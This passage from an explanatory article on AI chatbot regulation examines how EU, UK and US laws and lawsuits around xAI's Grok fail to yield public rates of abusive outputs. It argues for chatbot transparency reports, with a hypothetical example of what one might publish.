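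The AI Act also has a rule that could help regulators by requiring companies whose models pose a systemic risk, as the law defines it, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. xAI also signed the safety chapter of a voluntary code in which companies commit to identifying risks from violent, hateful and illegal content. Neither the reporting rule nor the code requires xAI to publish its rate of abusive outputs or open Grok's private conversations to researchers.

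Vergnolle argues that the DSA already applies more widely than X assumes, because Grok is either part of X or a "related system" that X should have assessed. The Commission could adopt that view in its decision, but until it does, researchers can't count on using the DSA to get data from Grok's own app.

Britain has a similar gap. In February 2026, the communications regulator Ofcom (2026) explained that the Online Safety Act doesn't cover every chatbot. Images that a chatbot creates without searching the internet are generally outside the act unless they are pornographic or users can share them with each other on the service. Ofcom therefore couldn't investigate whether the standalone version of Grok had created illegal images. Since February 6, a new law has made it a crime to create or request such images of someone without their consent. Prosecutors can use it to pursue users, but it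 doesn't help anyone count the images.

### What other authorities have demanded

Ofcom opened its investigation into X on January 12, 2026. It sent X legally binding requests for information, and X could face fines if its answers are late, incomplete or inaccurate. Ofcom can therefore see data that researchers can't, but doesn't have to publish it.

On October 14, Ofcom narrowed the investigation to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that some accounts without verified ages had been able to see pornography under certain conditions, and that X had fixed this problem, which wasn't directly related to the reports about Grok. Ofcom hasn't decided whether X broke the law. It planned another update before the end of the year. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

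X has separately begun sending Ofcom quarterly figures on how quickly it reviews users' reports of suspected hate and terrorist content. X met its targets in the first report, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), but Ofcom remained concerned about how X handles such content. Review speed doesn't measure how common such content is. If Grok posts 1,000 hateful replies and users report ten, X could review all ten within an hour and meet its target while the other 990 stay online.

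In the United States, the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies on November 23, 2026. They sued under consumer protection laws, so their cases can cover Grok's own app and website as well as X. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports that Virginia accuses the companies of removing standard safeguards and misleading people about the restrictions they announced in January. xAI, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, replied that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse its tool.

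Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each willful violation, so the court may need to count violations. It might count either misleading statements or misled consumers. Ten statements would bring a penalty of $25,000, while 100,000 consumers would bring one of $250 million. Neither total would show how often Grok produces abuse. Both lawsuits rely heavily on news reports, but the states could seek internal records as the cases proceed.

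As enacted, California's SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, requires operators to report annually from July 2027 how many times they referred users to crisis services. They must also describe their procedures for handling users' suicidal thoughts. Like a count of flags, the number of referrals depends partly on how well the company detects distress, and it wouldn't show how often the chatbot encouraged suicide.

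| Law or case | What the company has to provide | Type of requirement |
|---|---|---|
| DSA, Articles 34 and 35 | Risk assessments and measures to reduce risks | Policy |
| DSA, Article 40 | Data for researchers | Access, from which researchers could estimate a rate |
| EU AI Act | Reports of serious incidents, for models with systemic risk | List of incidents, not necessarily public |
| Ofcom's investigation | Evidence about risk assessments and safety measures | Policy, plus any data Ofcom requests |
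| X's reports to Ofcom | Time taken to review users' reports | Speed of response |
| Virginia and Oregon lawsuits | Changes in conduct and payments, if the states win | No regular reporting in the main demands |
| California's SB 243 | Number of crisis referrals and a description of procedures | Count and policy |

### The case for transparency reports

A more direct solution would be for chatbot companies to publish regular reports on harmful outputs, as social media companies do. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor proposed this in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute while the EU's AI Act was still a draft. For each type of harm, a company would explain how it defines and detects the harm, report how often users encountered it, and assess how well the company's safeguards and enforcement had worked.

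The reports would cover people using chatbots to hurt others, people relying on bad advice, and harmful outputs that nobody asked for. Narayanan and Kapoor would exempt developers of open models that people run on their own computers, since the developers can't see how people use them. Companies that host those models for customers would still have to report.

They argue that this is feasible because a company needs to analyze only a small sample of conversations, and software can do much of the work. That is true for common harms. Measuring rare abuse requires a larger sample and people to check many of the labels, but a company with millions of users can afford that.

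#### Privacy

A company can publish a rate without publishing any conversations, but anyone outside the company who checks the rate has to read some of them, which creates a privacy problem. Auditors could work on the company's own systems, with names removed, and take away only their counts. This would reduce the risk but not eliminate it, because some conversations would still identify people.

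The objection is much weaker for public posts. Bekavac and Palmieri point out that X sold equivalent access for $5,000 a month, which makes it hard to argue that the data was too sensitive for vetted researchers.

#### Gaming

If regulators or customers judge companies by a single figure, companies have a reason to lower it without reducing abuse. Suppose a chatbot sends ten million replies to people and 1,000 are abusive, a rate of 0.01%. The company could halve the rate by adding ten million automated coding requests to the total. It could also choose a classifier that misses more abuse, or make the chatbot refuse so many requests that it becomes less useful.

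Fixed rules about what to count would prevent some of this, as would auditors the company can't replace. The DSA already requires outside audits of platforms' risk management, but Bekavac and Palmieri report that X changed auditors after receiving the only critical report in the first round.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to resist because the figures could damage their reputations or expose them to lawsuits. This is a good reason to make the reports mandatory. If they are voluntary, a company can avoid giving its critics evidence by not counting its failures, and can then say it knows of no widespread problem.

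#### Incomparable definitions

Companies define abuse differently, and their classifiers miss different amounts of it. Suppose two companies' chatbots each give abusive replies 0.1% of the time. If one company detects 90% of the abusive replies and the other detects 30%, they will report rates of 0.09% and 0.03%, assuming no false alarms, and the chatbot from the company with the better classifier will appear three times as abusive.

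Regulators could make companies' figures comparable by having one auditor apply the same definition to random samples from every company. A cheaper option is to give every company the same labeled examples and publish how each company's classifier performs on them. Neither would settle disagreements about what should count as abuse, but readers would know that two figures measured the same thing. Even without comparable definitions, a company's figures would be useful for tracking its own chatbot if it kept its definition and method the same.

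### A figure outsiders could use

A usable figure needs enough detail for someone else to repeat the count. The table shows what a company might publish for one month. The chatbot and numbers are hypothetical.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Definition | Replies that insult, threaten or demean a real person, including the user, with labeled examples |
| Product and period | All replies in the consumer app, March 1 to 31 |
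| Model and settings | Model version, system prompt and filters, with the date of every change |
| Total | 300 million replies |
| Sample | 200,000 replies drawn at random, including any that the company or user later deleted |
| Abusive replies found | 80, or 0.040% (95% confidence interval: 0.032% to 0.050%) |
| Possible missed cases | Up to 0.015% more, because people read 20,000 random unflagged replies and found no abuse |
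| Estimated number | 120,000 abusive replies, plus up to 45,000 missed ones |
| Context | Users had asked for 62 of the 80 |
| Severity | Three of the 80 were threats |
| Outside check | An auditor drew a separate random sample and published the result |

A company that excludes some conversations, such as those from business accounts or users who opt out of data collection, should state what share of replies it excluded. It should also publish daily rates, so that short episodes are visible. If its chatbot replies in public, the company should also report how many views the abusive replies received and how many of those replies it deleted. Researchers who had saved some of the deleted replies could then check whether the company had counted them.
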